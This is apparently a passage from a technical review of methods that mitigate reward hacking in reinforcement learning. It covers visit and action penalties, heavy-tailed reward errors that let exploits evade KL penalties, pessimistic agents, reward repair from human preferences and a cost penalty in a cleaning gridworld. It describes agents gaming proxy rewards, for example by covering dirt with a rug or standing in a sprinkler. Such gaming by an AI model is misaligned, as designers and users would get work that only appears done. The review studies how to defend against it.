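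The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. If we measure each gain over the trusted policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain.

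In practice, a second neural network has to estimate how much the visits differ. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of the simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. On the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds.

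| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. On the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalty on visits also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. On the COVID task it achieved only 11%, possibly because good policies there are far from the trusted one. On the tomato grid it beat training on the true reward, so the agent trained on the true reward had evidently not found the best policy.

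These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. Penalising visits also didn't always beat penalising actions. A χ² penalty that counted only states, not the actions taken in them, scored −2.18 on traffic, hardly better than the trusted policy.

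However, the agent can't use any state-action pair that the trusted policy never visits, because d₀ is zero there and the penalty is infinite. If the only better behaviour passes through such a pair, the agent can't adopt it.

Penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to diverge as developers train models on long conversations and tool use.

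### When a KL penalty fails completely

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how large the errors in a reward can get. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error X. The error is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true reward isn't, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the trusted policy, but earn no more true reward than the trusted policy does.

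For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. A policy could copy the trusted policy except that, once in 100,000 outputs, it picks one with an error above a million. That raises the average error by more than 10 at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If the error exceeded x with probability e^(−x) instead, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

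Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on visited states has the same weakness. A χ² penalty is safer if the error has a finite variance, because the inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee then limits the rise in average error to the error's standard deviation times √χ². In the 1/x³ example, raising the average error by 10 would therefore require a χ² of at least 133.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the true reward indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward.

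They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found roughly normal distributions, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. The best one they found was so unlikely that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. A pass-or-fail grader can't produce a heavy tail because its rewards are bounded, but bounded rewards can still favour an exploit. If an exploit earns 1 where ordinary answers earn 0, and the trusted model writes it once in a million answers, it becomes more common than ordinary answers once β falls below about 0.07.

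The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the 1/x³ example, the trusted policy produces an error above a million about once in 10¹⁸ tries, so an agent that explores by sampling would almost certainly never see one. As with reward tampering, this protection lasts only while exploration stays weak.

### Avoiding whatever is uncertain

An optimistic agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to its rating of an action. A pessimistic agent subtracts the same amount:

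optimistic rating = estimate + κ × uncertainty

pessimistic rating = estimate − κ × uncertainty

Suppose the agent knows that a familiar action is worth 5, and it estimates a new action at 4 with an uncertainty of 2. With κ = 1, the optimist rates the new action 6 and tries it, while the pessimist rates it 2 and chooses the familiar one. The optimist's uncertainty then shrinks as it collects data. The pessimist collects no data on the new action, so its uncertainty stays the same and it keeps choosing the familiar action, even if the new one is really worth 10.

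Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it:

rating = Q / ( 1 + λ (0.5 σ_m + 0.5 σ_h) )

Q is the average of five separate value estimates, σ_m measures how much those estimates differ, and σ_h measures how much human annotators disagree about the reward. With λ = 1 and σ_m = σ_h = 2, an estimate of 4 falls to 1.3.

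The formula is pessimistic only when estimates are positive. With the same disagreements, an estimate of −4 becomes −1.3, which is higher than a −3 with no uncertainty. In a task where most rewards are penalties, the formula would therefore draw the agent towards uncertain actions.

Singha tested the method on a six-by-six grid where a trap gives 4 on every visit, and the goal gives 10 and ends the episode. Ordinary Q-learning visited the trap about 16 times per episode and collected 57.8 in proxy reward, while its true return was −19.8. Since 57.8 is far more than the goal's reward of 10, the failure comes from the wrong reward rather than from exploration.

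| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both disagreements measured, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by disagreement between value estimates only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | 0 |

Disagreement between value estimates doesn't reliably protect against a wrong reward, because it tends to shrink as all five estimates learn that reward. Disagreement between annotators persists, but the annotators here were simulated. One stayed close to the true cost, one mildly favoured the traps and one gave the traps random scores, so they disagreed about the traps by design. If real annotators all liked a trap, this method would not detect it.

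The agent also seems to have missed the good behaviour. Its true return was −4.0, which is hard to reconcile with reliably reaching a goal worth 10, although Singha describes the agent as converging on the goal. The paper also gives the gap between proxy and true return as 3.2, but the returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, work out pessimism for an idealised agent. It keeps a list of possible worlds with a probability for each, and takes the most probable ones until they cover more than a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then follows

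the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π) over those worlds

Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.5 in every world, while a new action is worth 1 in a world with 90% probability and 0 in another with 10%. A pessimistic agent that covers 80% of its belief considers only the first world and tries the new action. One that covers 95% considers both worlds and keeps to the familiar action, because the new one is worth 0 in the worst case, even though it is worth 0.9 on average. The optimistic agent that inspired this design uses the maximum value over worlds instead of the minimum.

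A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can choose actions for it, as with the Mentee agent described earlier. Before each move, the agent samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if that policy would do sufficiently better in the sampled world than the agent would do in its own worst case.

This agent provably has the same long-run guarantees as Mentee. If it is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will also never cause any event from a broad class unless the mentor has caused that event first. The designer doesn't have to name the event in advance.

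Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that no computer could carry out the agent's calculations in general. The agent may never try a better behaviour if the mentor doesn't demonstrate it. Cohen and Hutter also mention an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Finding reward errors and correcting them

Another option is to explore widely in a simulator, correct any reward errors found there and train again. Data from reward-free exploration suit this well because the designer can reuse them after each correction. Recent evidence supports a narrower version, in which a person compares the agent's current behaviour with a reference.

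Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction g to the written reward:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method trains a policy on the current reward, then shows people pairs of episodes, one from that policy and one from a reference policy that need not be very good. People say which episode they prefer, the program updates g to fit their answers, and training starts again. Where the original proxy ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps g close to zero. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one. It weakens both tendencies over time, in case the proxy undervalues good behaviour.

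On Jueng's +20 board, people would compare a walk into the pit with a reference walk to the goal and prefer the goal, so the method would lower the pit's reward. If another pit paid +8, the next policy might go there, so the method repeats the comparison after each correction. On the +5 board, the proxy reward already ranks the goal above the pit, so the method would change it very little and the agent would stay stuck.

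Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on reward-hacking benchmarks from Pan and colleagues. The method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. A formula generated the preferences, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes people make.

The method checks for errors mainly in states the current policy visits. It can optionally compare other policies when they would be more informative, and a version with this option has a theoretical guarantee in small problems. The benchmark results support correcting a reward from observed behaviour, but they don't test whether broad coverage finds errors that these targeted comparisons miss. The audits of exposure described earlier have a similar limitation.

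This approach loses less good behaviour than the others, because the final agent can explore freely under the corrected reward. It requires people's time and a setting where exploits do no real harm.

### Penalising known exploits

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises the reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a simple version that replaces the limit with a fixed penalty. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

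Covering dirt and picking it up both earn +1, and delivering it earns nothing more under the proxy. Cleaning every cell honestly and covering every cell therefore give the same total, although covering is quicker. The cost is 1 for each use of the rug and 1 for dirt the robot is still carrying at the end. The training reward is

change in proxy reward + potential-based shaping − 2 × cost

Leaving the shaping aside, covering a cell now earns −1, picking up dirt without delivering it also earns −1, and a delivery earns +1.

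| | Proxy reward only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final proxy reward (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Dirt covered | 2 | 0 |

The agent with the cost stopped using the rug, but it also had the advantage of 300 more training episodes and 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the level of the agent without the cost. The cost removed the reason to hide dirt, but the agent apparently needed the demonstrations to learn to deliver it.

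Osei proves that in every episode

change in proxy reward = deliveries + total cost

A hard limit of K on the cost would therefore guarantee that the number of deliveries is at least the rise in the proxy reward minus K. A robot that does nothing also satisfies this guarantee, since its deliveries, rise in proxy reward and cost are all zero. The identity depends on the cost covering every way to fool the sensor, which is easy to ensure on this grid and hard elsewhere.

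For the agent with the cost, the identity is 3 = 2 + 1. Since this agent covered nothing, the remaining 1 must be dirt it never delivered, which conflicts with Osei's statement that the final policy contains no abandoned dirt. The other agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its final proxy reward of 23 means that three cells no longer looked dirty, but the check of the identity includes only two.

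The agent with the penalty earned 2 − 1 = 1 under its training reward, excluding shaping, when 4 was available. The corrected reward favours honest cleaning, so the agent failed either to explore or to learn. Every batch included the demonstrations, which suggests that it failed to learn.

### Which approach suits which failure?

Jueng's two boards show how the choice of method depends on the failure. Nobody has run these tests, so the table lists the expected effect of each method on an agent that has settled on the pit.

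| Approach | Pit pays +5 | Pit pays +20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving the current policy | Stays at the pit | Stays at the pit |
| Penalty for leaving a policy that reaches the goal | Goal | Goal, if the penalty is strong enough |
| Pessimism about untried moves | Stays at the pit | Stays at the pit, unless something marks its reward as doubtful |
| Correcting the reward from comparisons | Little change, so stays at the pit | Goal, if the correction is large enough and the agent finds the goal |
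| Cost for entering a pit | Goal, if the cost is large enough and the agent finds the goal | Same |

The size of a correction matters. Cutting the pit's reward from +20 to +5 would remove the wrong-reward problem but cause the exploration failure that Jueng observed, while cutting it to −10 would avoid both.

A method that prevents reward hacking can also preserve a suboptimal shortcut, because it discourages unusual behaviour whether or not that behaviour is good. Suppose a trusted policy usually takes one of the two routes and takes the other once in 32,000 episodes. A KL penalty with weight β keeps a policy that reaches the goal away from the +20 pit if β is above about 1.0. But a policy that walks into the +5 pit switches to the goal only if β is below about 0.23. A penalty strong enough to keep the first policy out of the +20 pit would therefore keep the second walking into the +5 pit.

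Staying near a trusted policy thus suits a wrong reward when that policy is already good. For an exploration failure, the designer should loosen the penalty for departing from the trusted policy or choose a better one. Pessimism suits tasks where a new mistake could be irreversible and a competent mentor is available, but it worsens an exploration failure. If an exploit ranks first under the written reward, the designer should correct the reward or add a cost before widening exploration. The agent may then need more exploration or demonstrations to find the behaviour that the new reward favours.
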